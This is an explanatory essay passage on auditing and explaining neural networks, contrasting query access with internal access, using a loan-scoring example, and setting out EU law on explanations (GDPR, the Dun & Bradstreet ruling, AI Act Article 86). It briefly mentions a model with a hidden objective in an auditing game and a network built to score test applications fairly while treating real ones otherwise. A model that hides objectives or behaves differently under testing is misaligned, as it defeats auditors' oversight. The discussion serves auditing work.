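A fault is easy to find with queries if you know roughly where to look. Two applications are enough to prove that a higher income can lower the score of someone with a high debt. LIME also needed no internal access to show that the classifier recognised wolves by the snow. Faults that nobody suspects are harder to find this way. In the auditing game, the team without access to the weights or training data failed to find the hidden objective. Internal access can direct attention to inputs that nobody would have thought to try. It also helps with the repair, since an engineer who wants to stop the score from falling needs to know that h2 is responsible.

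To check for discrimination, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's race. If the scores differ, the network uses that trait. This test is better than fitting a surrogate, as one of Rudin's examples shows. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate might match the model's predictions well but rely on race, wrongly suggesting that the model flagged someone because they are Black. Changing only the person's race would reveal the mistake, because the model's prediction would stay the same.

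Identical scores for every pair would not clear the lender, because a postcode can stand in for race. To check for this, the auditor needs to compare outcomes for real applicants from different groups, which the weights don't contain. A dishonest lender could also build a network that recognises made-up applications and scores them fairly. Internal access would help here, since an investigator might find the part of the network that recognises them, though this could be very hard in a large network.

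Scientists often want an explanation in order to learn about the world, for example which parts of a molecule make it act on a target. Such an explanation can be valuable even if it misdescribes the network, as long as it is right about molecules. Schuster and Boge note that SHAP scores can sometimes suggest possible causes, which experiments can then confirm. Query access is enough to produce such suggestions. Internal access may produce better ones, for instance if researchers can fit a simple formula to the activations of a hidden layer and recover a law the network has learned from its data. Either way, researchers have to test the suggestion against the world, because a network can learn coincidental patterns in its training data as readily as laws.

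Queries are least adequate when someone has to vouch for a system's safety. A person who certifies a network answers for its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. Schuster and Boge mention the argument that extensive testing can partly make up for not understanding a system, but object that it is unclear when the tests are numerous and varied enough. If a network makes no serious errors on a few hundred random loan applications, and future applicants resemble the ones in the test, that is good evidence that such errors are rare. A lender might accept this evidence, but anyone responsible for a system that could cause a disaster by failing once would need more.

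Someone with the loan network's weights can prove that more debt never raises the score. When a network has billions of weights, nobody can simply read such a guarantee off them. Internal access makes the guarantee easier to look for, but whoever certifies the network may still have to rely mostly on tests.

### What EU law requires

European courts have had to decide how much explanation of an automated decision a person can demand. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. But Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good.

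A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should have to disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value she received for each factor. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The expert was in effect asking for transparency, in the sense of access.

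The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court held that a company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible enough.

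In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice said that it could be appropriate, for example, to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. One such explanation is "With a debt of about 0.433 instead of 0.5, you would have got the loan", which the lender could produce by querying its own network.

Under the ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Companies therefore have no general right to keep their algorithms secret, and a national law can't exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can inspect information that the customer can't, which matters when there are signs that the customer was given false information,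 as there were in this case.

The words "actually applied" also suggest that a plausible surrogate is not enough if it misdescribes how the company used a person's data. A company with a simple scoring formula should have no trouble meeting this requirement. A lender with a very large network can easily report what would have changed the result but may find it much harder to describe accurately the principles the network applied.

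The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in it and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

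The Act's general application date was originally 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new date concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming a blanket extension. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so postponing those sections doesn't by itself change when it applies. But those sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

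When Article 86 applies, the lender has to describe the system's role in a refusal. An explanation of the network isn't enough for that, because the lender also has to say what its staff did with the score, for example whether a loan officer could have overruled it.
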